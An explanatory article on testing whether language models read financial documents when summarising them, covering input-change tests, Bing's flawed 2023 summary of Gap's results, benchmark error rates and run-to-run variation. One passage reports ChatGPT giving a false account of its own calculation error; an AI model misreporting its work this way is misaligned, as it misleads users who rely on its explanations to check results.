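# Whether language models can reliably summarise financial data, and what changing the input shows

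## Why one correct summary cannot show that a model reads its data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a fragment at a time. It responds to what a user types or uploads by using patterns learned from a very large body of writing, such as which fragments tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often use them to summarise long financial documents. American listed companies, for example, file an annual report called the 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 1,000 of these filings and found that the management commentary alone averaged about 17,500 words and nearly 490 numbers.

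Anyone can check a summary for accuracy by comparing it with the accounts. A match gives good reason to trust the next summary only if the model worked from the accounts, and a summary can match them for other reasons. Here, a model "reads" its data if its output changes when the relevant data change and stays the same when they do not. This is called tracking for short, and the definition applies whether or not the model understands accounting. The reference data are the document, table or file that the summary ought to report.

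### What a summary draws on

A model can get a figure from its parameters or from its context. Parameters are the numerical weights set during training. According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), the largest models have hundreds of billions of them, and they store the model's knowledge. Producing a figure from this store rather than from the supplied document is recall. Context is everything in front of the model during a conversation, including instructions, documents and earlier answers. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) defines it more technically as the sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) visible to the model while it generates text.

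A summary does not show where its numbers came from, and uploading a document does not guarantee that the model uses it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied context, since it can conflict with what they learned in training. Examining the model's internal workings would settle the matter if anyone could do it reliably, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Researchers disagree even about how models do simple arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) traces separate groups of neurons for hundreds, tens and units, whereas earlier work held that models use a collection of rules of thumb. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from comparing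 models' inputs with their outputs.

A financial summary contains figures copied from the accounts (revenue of 480), figures the summariser has to compute (growth of 20%), and judgements ("a strong year"). Cao and colleagues counted the numbers in summaries by Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, and found that about 2.7 of every 11 appeared nowhere in the source report. Checking by hand, they traced 86% of these to simple operations such as rounding, subtraction and rates of change.

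A model can copy a figure accurately from a document and still give the wrong figure. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about SEC filings to three current models. They checked whether each scored number matched its source and, separately, whether it referred to what the answer claimed. Between 95% and 99% of the numbers matched their source. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82%, depending on the model, had the right digits and arithmetic but the wrong company, period, unit or quantity. For example, when asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a games company, the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That figure appears in a real holdings report, but it belongs to one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645. Zhu and colleagues add that the filings are public and may be in the models'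 training data. Their checks make it less likely, but not impossible, that a model recalled a number without reading anything.

### Four routes to the same 20%

Take a company whose accounts show revenue of 400 last year and 480 this year, in millions. A headline above the table announces growth of 20%. A model summarises the document, and the summary gives revenue as "up 20%". That is correct, since (480 − 400) / 400 = 0.20. At least four procedures would produce it:

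- Reading: find both revenue figures in the table, subtract and divide.
- Recall: recognise the company and the year, and produce the growth rate that news reports printed at the time.
- Fixed answer: write "up 20%" whatever the document contains.
- Copying: take the percentage from the headline and leave the table alone.

Models do all the things, other than reading the data, that could explain a correct summary. They can produce financial figures without being given a document. They also commonly copy text. In the summaries that Cao and colleagues studied, 30% to 40% of the sentences came almost word for word from the report.

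Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found models that came very close to giving a fixed answer. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 additional samples of financial writing and had it summarise 240 financial texts. The original model put invented currency amounts into 5.4% of its summaries. The retrained version did so in 82.5%, and a version trained on a further 2,500 samples of financial questions and arithmetic did so in 90.8%. Stock phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" and "operating cash flow of USD 1011 million" appeared in up to 37–50% of the retrained models' outputs, for unrelated inputs. Such a model would have looked accurate when summarising a company whose revenue happened to be USD 3.3 billion. These are small models with light training, so their error rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

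If we change 480 to 500 in the table but leave the headline alone, growth becomes 100/400, or 25%. A model that reads the table gives 25%, while one that recalls the figure, gives a fixed answer or copies the headline still gives 20%.

The general point takes a little notation. Treat each procedure as a function f that takes a document d and returns a growth rate. For the original document d₀,

f_read(d₀) = f_recall(d₀) = f_fixed(d₀) = f_copy(d₀) = 20%.

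For any correct function, infinitely many others match it at d₀ but give wrong answers on some or all other inputs. Running d₀ again does not help, because each of the four procedures gives the answer "20%" with probability 1. Each such answer therefore multiplies the odds between any two procedures by 1, leaving them unchanged. Someone who began by thinking recall twice as likely as reading should still think so after a thousand identical summaries. On the altered document, reading gives "25%" with probability 1, while recall, the fixed answer and copying give it with probability 0, so one such answer rules out all three listed rivals to reading.

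These procedures are idealised. Real models choose their words partly at random, so repeating an input can expose a model that guesses. But repetition measures only consistency, so it cannot distinguish the four procedures here, which are all perfectly consistent. A real model may also mix procedures, reading the table for an obscure company and recalling the figures of a famous one. A pass on one altered document is then only weak evidence that the model will pass on the next, and how many passes are enough is a separate statistical question.

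### Choosing what to change

In an input-change test, the tester alters the reference data in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The expected change is how much the output would differ if the model read the data correctly. The tester has to work this out beforehand because it is sometimes zero.

Suppose the tester doubles both original figures, to 800 and 960, a much larger change than turning 480 into 500. The increase is still (960 − 800) / 800 = 20%, because any common multiplier cancels out. All four procedures therefore give the right answer, and the test does not distinguish between them.

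| Document | Reading | Recall | Fixed answer | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 480, headline 20% (original) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 400 and 500, headline still 20% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 400 and 500, headline changed to 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 400 and 500, headline deleted | 25% | 20% | 20% | no figure |
| 800 and 960, headline still 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Another company's real accounts, growth and headline 7% | 7% | 7% | 20% | 7% |

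Doubling both years' revenue leaves the correct growth rate at 20%, so the percentage can't show whether a model read the new data or recalled the old answer. The change can still expose other faults. A program with 400 fixed in its denominator would return 160/400, or 40%. If the summary also states this year's revenue, a model that reads the data would report 960, while one that recalls the original figure would report 480.

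The row for another company shows why a large collection of genuine filings is a weaker test than it looks. Reading, recall and copying all pass it, and only the fixed answer fails. Using accounts published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, rules out recall but not copying.

If the table shows 500 under a headline of "up 20%", the document contradicts itself. A careful analyst might well report the company's stated 20% and add that the table implies 25%, and marking that answer as a failure would enforce a rule that nobody had stated. The tester could tell the model to calculate the percentage from the table. Correcting the headline to 25% would remove the contradiction, but the model could then copy the right answer from the headline. Deleting the headline is probably the cleanest option, though it makes the document less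 like the ones people actually upload.

### Where the method comes from

Programmers faced the same problem long before chatbots. Testing a program requires an oracle, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and for many programs no practical oracle exists. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed starting from a test the program has passed, assuming the program is faulty anyway, and building new inputs whose outputs must have a known relation to the old one. In a network where every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination should leave the shortest distance unchanged, whatever that distance is.

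One of their examples is similar to the case of 400 and 480. A program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by checking the middle entry and then moving to the upper or lower half. It has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half. A search for 25 still correctly returns position 6, because it doesn't need any of the skipped entries. Searches for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25 in the list, fail.

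Another example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations should not change the solution, and swapping two columns of coefficients should only reorder its numbers. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that solves one set of three equations correctly. Substituting the solution back into the equations confirms it, so even a complete check of that answer does not reveal the fault. When they swap two of the equations, the program reports that no solution exists.

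Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. In the revenue example, Rᵢ holds when the two documents differ only in this year's revenue, which is c in one and c′ in the other. If last year's revenue is p, Rₒ requires the reported growth to differ by (c′ − c)/p, which here is 20/400, or five percentage points.

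Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea into language processing with a method called CheckList. It distinguishes invariance tests, where changing the input should not change the output, from directional expectation tests, where the output should move in a stated way. They tried both on commercial services that rate a text as positive or negative. With Google's service, changing a place name in a tweet about an airline changed the rating in 20.8% of cases, and adding a plainly negative phrase, such as "You are lame", made the rating more positive in 34.6%. These results are for 2019 versions of the services, but the distinction is still used. They also warned against reading too much into a pass, describing models that had passed their fairness checks as "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

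A tester needs both changes that should alter the summary and changes that should not. A fixed answer passes every test that requires the output to stay the same, while a procedure that picks percentages at random passes nearly every test that asks only for some difference. Financial figures are easier to test this way than most text because the tester can often say exactly how large the difference should be. If 480 became 500 and the summary went from 20% to 37%, it would have responded to the change but would still be wrong.

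Existing tests tend to check that the output stays equivalent when the input is altered. This was the most common requirement among the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from 44 papers, 17 of them for summarisation. One relation just repeats the input and expects the same result. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4 and two open models, using tasks other than summarisation, and 18% of the tests reported a failure. When they examined 937 reported failures by hand, only around 60% were real. Sometimes the alteration had accidentally changed the meaning of the text, and sometimes both outputs were acceptable. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that even a real failure does not show its cause, which may be in the surrounding software or deep in the model.

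Numbers reduce the first of these problems but do not remove it. *NumPert* (2025) tests whether models can judge claims against evidence. It separates rewordings that keep a true claim true, such as changing "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars", from random replacements that make it false. The tester must still decide how far a number can be rounded before it counts as an error.

Cao and colleagues made this kind of change to financial reports. More than 60% of the text that GPT-4 copied from the original reports came from the first fifth. GPT-4 could have been picking whatever came first, or it could have been picking what mattered, since the commentary in a 10-K begins with an overview. Both procedures would choose the same sentences from an ordinary report, so Cao and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs. A model that picks what matters should still choose the same material after it has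 moved, and Claude 2 largely did. Its choices were spread evenly over the shuffled text but still came disproportionately from the opening of the original. GPT-4 continued to favour the beginning of the text, even though the paragraphs there were now arbitrary. The GPT-4 result rests on 100 shuffled reports, and both models date from 2023.

### A calculation that worked once

In an accountant's experiment from the same year, ChatGPT answered a question correctly but failed on the next input. Hurst (2023) described the experiment in *Don't expect too much from AI, after all, it's not only human…*, published on the website of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Hurst asked what 3,200 in 100 years' time would be worth now if inflation stayed at 2%. ChatGPT first compounded in the wrong direction and gave 23,180.80, which Hurst attributed to the phrasing of the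 question. When Hurst reworded it, ChatGPT used the right formula, 3,200 / 1.02¹⁰⁰, and its answer was correct to within a fraction of a unit. Hurst then raised the inflation rate, kept the amount and period the same, and went back to the wording of the first question.

| Inflation rate | Growth factor over 100 years, ChatGPT | Growth factor, correct | Present value, ChatGPT | Present value, correct |
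|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.244 | 7.245 | 441.41 | 441.71 |
| 2.5% | 7.1779 | 11.81 | 445.44 | 270.87 |
| 3% | 5.743 | 19.22 | 557.11 | 166.51 |

Higher inflation must make a future sum worth less today, but ChatGPT's present values rise both times inflation does. This shows an error even without the correct columns for comparison. CheckList calls this kind of check a directional expectation test.

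ChatGPT failed only at raising a number to the hundredth power. It put the new rate into the right formula each time, even with the earlier wording, so its output did depend on the input. Perhaps it was familiar with the value of 1.02¹⁰⁰ from training but not with that of 1.025¹⁰⁰, though the conversation is also consistent with a lucky first calculation.

ChatGPT's explanation of the error was no help. A day or two later, Hurst asked whether the calculation for 2.5% was correct. The reply contained an apology and a calculation for 3%, this time nearly right at 167.13. When Hurst asked what had gone wrong, the explanation was that the original answer had mistakenly used 2.5% instead of the intended 3%, even though Hurst had asked about 2.5%.

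This was one conversation with an early chatbot that had no calculator. In a follow-up a month later, *How much to expect from AI* (2023), Hurst reported that a reader had said ChatGPT was not optimised for calculation and had suggested a plug-in for Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service. Newer systems generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes particular gains from this in mathematics, so the bad arithmetic reflects the chatbots of 2023.

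## Bing's summary of Gap's results in 2023, and how accurate such summaries are now

In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. According to *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023), the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi asked it for the "key takeaways" from the latest quarterly results of Gap, the American clothing company. Bing produced a fluent summary, then a comparison with a competitor, Lululemon. According to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, Microsoft had recorded the searches the day before, so its staff had some time to check the answers.

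Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, checked Bing's summary and published the errors within about a week. The AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) preserves his post, including Bing's exact sentences. The table compares those sentences with the release Gap Inc. (2022) issued the previous November. An adjusted figure leaves out one-off items, such as the write-down (impairment charge) Gap took on its Yeezy Gap line. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

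| Item | Bing | Gap's release | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% | Correct |
| Comparable sales | Up 1% | Up 1% | Correct |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) | Wrong line, mislabelled as adjusted |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 unadjusted | Correct if adjusted |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) | Invented |
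| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) | Invented |
| Sales outlook, full year | Growth in the low double digits | Only a fourth-quarter outlook: down mid-single digits | Invented |
| Operating margin outlook | About 7% | None | Invented |
| Earnings per share outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 | None | Invented |

"Invented" here means only that a figure is not in the release. Brereton acknowledged that Bing might have taken the outlook for margin and earnings from another document. The $0.42 figure is harder to explain. Bing described it as adjusted for tax, among other things, but removing the tax benefit Gap disclosed gives $0.38 or $0.46, depending on which of Gap's two figures is used.

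Brereton also marked Bing's merchandise margin figure as wrong, giving 480 basis points as the adjusted fall. Gap's release gives that as the unadjusted fall, so Bing's figure was right. Brereton was careful and had the document open, but still confused the adjusted and unadjusted figures, as Bing had with gross margin.

Bing's figures for Lululemon were also unreliable. For example, Bing gave the gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9%, though its cash and inventory figures were correct. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gordon that the company expected mistakes during the preview period and wanted feedback to improve the system.

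The first sentence of Bing's summary was correct, and Brereton thought Bing had probably copied it from the release. Anyone who checked only that sentence would have trusted the rest. The worst errors came where the release had nothing to copy. Li and Liu found a similar pattern in controlled tests of the small models described earlier. When a text contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented a currency amount in 0.8% of its summaries, while the versions retrained on financial writing did so in 90% to 100%.

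### Errors in whole summaries

Bing's summary of Gap's results is a single example, so we can't estimate an error rate from it. Cao and colleagues estimated an error rate for slightly later models by checking every number in summaries of 20 annual reports by hand, and they sorted the errors into four types.

| Type of error | Example | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Net income of $39 million, with no source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
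| Arithmetic error | Loans of $300 million and $250 million added up to $600 million | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | A figure rounded to the wrong value | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | A profit of $75 million described as a debt | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Total, as published | | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

The gross margin Bing gave would count as a context mismatch, and the operating margin as a fabrication. Bing did much worse than the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Five of the nine items in its summary were fabricated, compared with under 1% of the numbers in their study.

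These rates are rough. The percentages imply about 250 checked numbers for each Claude model and 120 for GPT-4, so each model made six or fewer errors of each type. The rates for the error types add up to the published total only for Claude 2.1. One person did the checking, and in at least one printed example of a mismatch, the summary looks correct. It puts subscriptions at 89% of a company's 2018 revenue, and the sentence quoted from the report supports that.

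An error rate per number also understates the risk to a reader, who usually relies on the whole summary. If each of n numbers is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If n is each model's average number of figures per summary, that chance is 52% for Claude 2.0, 37% for Claude 2.1 and 29% for GPT-4. GPT-4 has the lowest chance only because it used half as many numbers.

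A model can avoid numerical errors by including no numbers. GPT-3.5 did this in 831 of 1,000 summaries, which Cao and colleagues rightly treated as a failure. Partial omissions are harder to score because people disagree about what a summary should contain. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a test on 495 annual reports, originally asked for "key" figures. It replaced that wording with a list, including net income, margins and cash flow, so that human annotators and models would look for the same things.

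Paragraph order also affects how much models copy. In the shuffling test described earlier, the share of sentences copied almost word for word from a single sentence of the report rose from 31% to 38% for Claude 2.0 and fell from 32% to 28% for GPT-4.

### Finding one figure

Even finding a stated figure, which should be the easiest part of summarising results, is not simple, because companies report the same quantity under their own labels, in different units and for different parts of the business. *LEDGER* (2026), which collects 4,999 annual reports for testing models, describes this problem.

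Markelevich (2025) describes a test on another 5,000 annual reports, which American companies filed between 2014 and 2023. The researchers asked a language model, which Markelevich does not name, for 26 accounting measures. They supplied the accounts as plain text, as web pages (HTML) or in XBRL, a format that attaches a machine-readable label to each figure. For measures in the main statements, such as total assets, the model was wrong 17.0% of the time with text, 14.7% with HTML and 9.5% with XBRL. For measures in the notes, such as current income tax, the error rates were 29.2%, 28.5% and 7.4%.

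About half the errors the researchers identified were in scale, such as reading thousands as millions. Scale errors affected 8.2% of answers from text and 0.1% of answers from XBRL. XBRL US, which published Markelevich's account, promotes the format, so it has an interest in this result.

The comparison changes the input in a way that should not change the answers, since a company's total assets are the same in any format. A model that relied purely on recall would have made the same errors in all three formats. The gap between formats is therefore evidence that the model used the files and that it read some of them badly. The comparison doesn't test reading alone, though, because the XBRL labels supply information that a reader of plain text has to work out.

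### Calculating from several figures

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested lookup and calculation together. They took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large American companies, hid a number in each, and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. Some of the 2,406 hidden numbers appeared in a table. Models had to calculate the others by comparing one measure across periods or categories (as for sales growth), combining two measures (as for a profit margin), or combining three or more.

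| Model | Overall | Lookup (1,606) | One measure compared (635) | Two measures (135) | Three or more (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations get more complex. That is true of GPT-4.1, but Gemini did slightly better on one- and two-measure calculations than on lookups. The last column covers only ten numbers, so one answer moves a score by ten points. A smaller set that people had labelled contained eight such numbers. Gemini restored six of them, and the other two leading models restored three each. The first row probably also contains a misprint, since Claude's scores by type imply an overall score of about 92%.

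The choice of questions also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all rated it as recoverable from the document. This filter probably removed some of the hardest cases, but it also let through some unanswerable ones. When they compared it with human judgement, 11 of the 287 accepted numbers were unanswerable. If the main set has the same proportion, about 4%, that is nearly as large as Claude's entire error rate. The reports were also public, so a model could in principle have recalled a hidden number.

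One example shows what the harder questions involve. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Models had to restore the price of the fund's stake. The table gave an ownership share of 18.1% and the matching share of the debt, $7.2 million. Gemini's steps were:

1. Total debt: 7.2 / 0.181 ≈ 39.7.
2. Value after debt: 62.1 − 39.7 = 22.4.
3. The fund's 90%: 0.9 × 22.4 ≈ 20.2, which is correct.

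GPT-4.1 and Claude calculated 90% of the full purchase price and answered 55.9. Their arithmetic was right, but they did not account for the debt in the table.

In FAITH, Claude scored 95.6% overall, and the two best models restored eight and nine of the ten hardest numbers. Later work sometimes misreports these results. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), which tests whether models can detect errors planted in accounts, wrongly cites FAITH as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on lookups to nearly zero on the hardest calculations.

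The drop is much steeper in spreadsheets. For *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) copied the layouts of eight real private-equity spreadsheets and filled them with fictitious companies and new values, so models could not recall the answers. They made two variants of each and asked each model about 500 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 82.4% correctly. The top three systems together correctly answered 94% of simple lookups, 76% of questions about totals, averages and extremes, and 67% of counting questions, but only 33% of questions asking for the median ratio of debt to earnings for every fund.

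Part of the explanation may be that small reading errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that reads each value correctly with probability 0.99 will read 100 values without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An average can still be nearly right after a few misread values, but a count or a sorted list will often be wrong. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that models should extract the values and leave the calculation to ordinary software. They did not test this. Their models had no calculator and received the spreadsheets only as plain text. Five of the six authors work at Qubera, a Zurich company.

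The results are also hard to interpret because the variants changed several things at once. For one spreadsheet, average accuracy across all ten systems was 70% on the original, 55% on the first variant and 86% on the second. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that the first variant was harder because they removed the column naming each company's fund. But according to their appendix, they removed it from the second variant too. The second variant also included averages below each fund, so a model could have copied some answers instead of calculating them.

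Models also have trouble reading charts and page images. Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *AI can't read an investor deck*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the same 25 calculations in two forms. The models got 18 to 20 right when a person had typed out the information, and 14 to 16 right from an image of the page. With no document they got at most one right, so recall explains little of these scores. However, typing out the relevant information does some of the reading for the model, and the sample is tiny. The publisher, Mercor, sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits from evidence that models still need such data.

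### How scoring rules change the error rate

Testers have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Ravnik and colleagues accepted numbers within 5% of the true value. Zhang and colleagues rounded both numbers to the precision of the coarser one and then required a match. These rules can give different results. If revenue is $1.23 billion, an answer of $1.24 billion passes the first rule and fails the second, while an answer of "$1 billion" fails the first and passes the second.

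Both rules are too loose for some input-change tests. In the earlier example, the tester raised revenue from 480 to 500. A model that still reported 480 would be only 4% off, which passes the first rule. It would also pass the second, because 500 is precise only to the nearest hundred and 480 rounds to 500. A tester therefore has to make the change larger than the tolerance or score a quantity that magnifies it, such as the growth rate, which here would be 20% instead of the correct 25%.

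Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* shows how much the rule can matter. Daloopa put 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer, to chatbots that could search the web. It supplied no documents, so the scores reflect searching as well as reading. Daloopa also sells a financial data tool, and Claude connected to that tool came first with 91.6%. Without it, the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, got very different scores depending on the rule:

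| Rule | Claude Opus 4.1 | ChatGPT (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.4% | 64.2% |
| Within 1% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Within 10% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Within 20% | 86.3% | 89.5% |

Refusals probably explain much of Claude's jump in the second row, which Daloopa attributes to rounding and similar near misses. By Daloopa's count, Claude declined to answer 159 of the 500 questions, leaving 341 attempts. A score of 86.3% on all 500 would require about 431 answers, so the looser scores must leave out at least some refusals that the exact score counts as wrong. Excluding all refusals from the exact score too would raise it from 31.4% to 46%, or to about 53% by Daloopa's own calculation.

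Whether a refusal should count as an error depends on the purpose. A refusal fails someone who needs the number, but it does less harm than a confident wrong answer, such as Bing's 5.9%.

Differences in how fiscal years are named can also make it unclear whether an answer is wrong. ChatGPT's exact score fell to 42.4% for companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year. One question was about the order backlog of Hazama Ando, a Japanese builder, at the end of fiscal 2022. Daloopa expected 10,969 million yen. Grok, another chatbot, answered 14,569 million and gave the date as March 2023. Daloopa treated that as the figure for fiscal 2023, but Japanese companies often name a financial year after the calendar year in which it begins, so Grok may have found the right number under that convention.

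### Results from the second half of 2026

The newest models do well on narrow tasks. In *FinGREAT* (2026), which tests how well models classify financial information from company filings, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 92.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol 92.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 92.1%. The margins of error are two to three points either way, so the order among these four means little. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as Astra, scored 79.3%, so the choice of model still matters a lot.

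Longer tasks remain harder. *Finance Agent v2*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on the work of a financial analyst. In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score, 57.9%, which included partial credit. When answers had to be perfect, every model scored below 46%. Vals AI reports that models can handle simple retrieval but not multi-step work that depends on precise numbers and industry conventions.

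Vals AI's *CorpFin* tested models on long credit agreements, which are contracts rather than financial accounts. Claude Opus 5 led in August with 73.2%. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had levelled off. Because they did so far below 100%, some answers marked wrong may be defensible answers that differ from the answer key.

Smaller models that anyone can download are less accurate. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten of them on 90 company filings, 89 of them from 2026, so the models are unlikely to have answered from memory. Each model saw three pages and had to give a figure and quote the passage that supported it. The models produced 5,293 correct answers in the basic version of the test, or about 60% if each attempted all 875 answerable questions. They were told to quote a complete line, but the scoring accepted part of one. Requiring a complete line would have disqualified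 923 of those answers and cut the average to 50%.

None of these tests scores a whole summary. The closest guide is the study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, in which 95% to 99% of the numbers in current models' answers about company filings matched their source. If the same rates held for summaries with 11 numbers, and errors were independent, 10% to 43% of summaries would contain at least one number that did not match. That range doesn't count numbers with the right digits but the wrong company, period or label.

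## The same report summarised many times

A chatbot that summarises one annual report 50 times will usually produce 50 different texts. Wang and Wang (2025) measured this variation in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* by giving OpenAI models the same financial material 50 times over 50 days. They covered five kinds of task and collected about 3.4 million outputs. The models they tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) are far less capable than those of late 2026.

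For tasks with a short answer, the strictest measure is the share of items that got the same answer in all 50 runs:

| Task | Items | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence from an annual report look forward? | 10,000 | 92.2% | 96.2% | – |
| Is a news sentence positive, negative or neutral? | 4,838 | 81.1% | 88.3% | – |
| Which of five stances on interest rates does a Federal Reserve sentence take? | 1,096 | 65.3% | 55.7% | – |
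| Will a company's earnings rise or fall? | 1,000 | 93.7% | 97.3% | 94.9% |
| How much will the company earn? | 1,000 | 10.9% | 32.8% | 29.2% |

The result in the last row is less bad than it looks, because any two of GPT-4o's forecasts for the same company differed by only 2% on average, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Wang and Wang also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If P is the share of pairs of runs that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, then κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For every task with fixed labels, κ was between 0.86 and 0.99.

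### Fifty summaries of one document

Only GPT-4o-mini did the summarising. It summarised 1,000 management commentaries from annual reports and 1,000 presentations from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. Wang and Wang compared the summaries in three ways:

| Measure | Commentaries | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of meaning (1 = identical) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
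| Average difference in length | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Pairs of summaries with the same tone | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Documents whose 50 summaries all had the same tone | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Kappa for tone | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Summaries of presentations agree on tone more often than summaries of commentaries, but their kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement. About 94% of the presentation summaries were positive, so two of them would match 87% of the time by chance, compared with 51% for commentaries.

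None of these measures checks the figures. If two summaries were identical except that one reported growth of 20% and the other 25%, they would have the same length, probably the same tone, and nearly the same score for meaning. The 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the summaries covered the same subjects, but weak evidence that they contained the same numbers.

Factual answers seem to vary less than judgements. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), the model DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Answers about which data the paper used had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for all questions.

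More recent models can have very stable overall scores. *QuantEval* (2026), a test of financial questions and trading code, ran three commercial models three times each. The standard deviation of their scores on questions and reasoning was below half a percentage point. But individual answers can still change between runs when the overall score is stable. Two runs that each score 70% could give different answers to as many as 60% of the questions, if they fail on different ones.

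### Why identical input gives different output

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word has a 60% chance of being "strong" and a 40% chance of being "solid". The chance of "strong" rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. At zero the software always picks "strong". Each word then becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word can change everything after it.

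Wang and Wang set the temperature to zero, so random draws cannot explain the variation they found. Rounding can explain it, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of addition can therefore change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

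The order of addition can change because servers process users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Thinking Machines Lab, a research company quoted by Willison (2025), identified this as the main cause. It sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to The Signal, a newsletter, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this variation was not an error. Reasoning models are more exposed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small early difference can change their whole chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

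People who run a model on their own machine can avoid most of this variation. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* compared local models with models that companies host online, all at temperature zero. The local models reproduced their output 95.6% of the time, and the hosted ones 22.1%.

Companies can also change a hosted model without telling its users. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, list these silent updates among the causes of variation, and note that some models have no temperature setting. Such a change may have affected Wang and Wang's Federal Reserve results. For both models, the average agreement between pairs of runs was below the lower quartile, so a few unusual runs must have pulled it down. A temporary change in the service could have caused this, but so could other faults.

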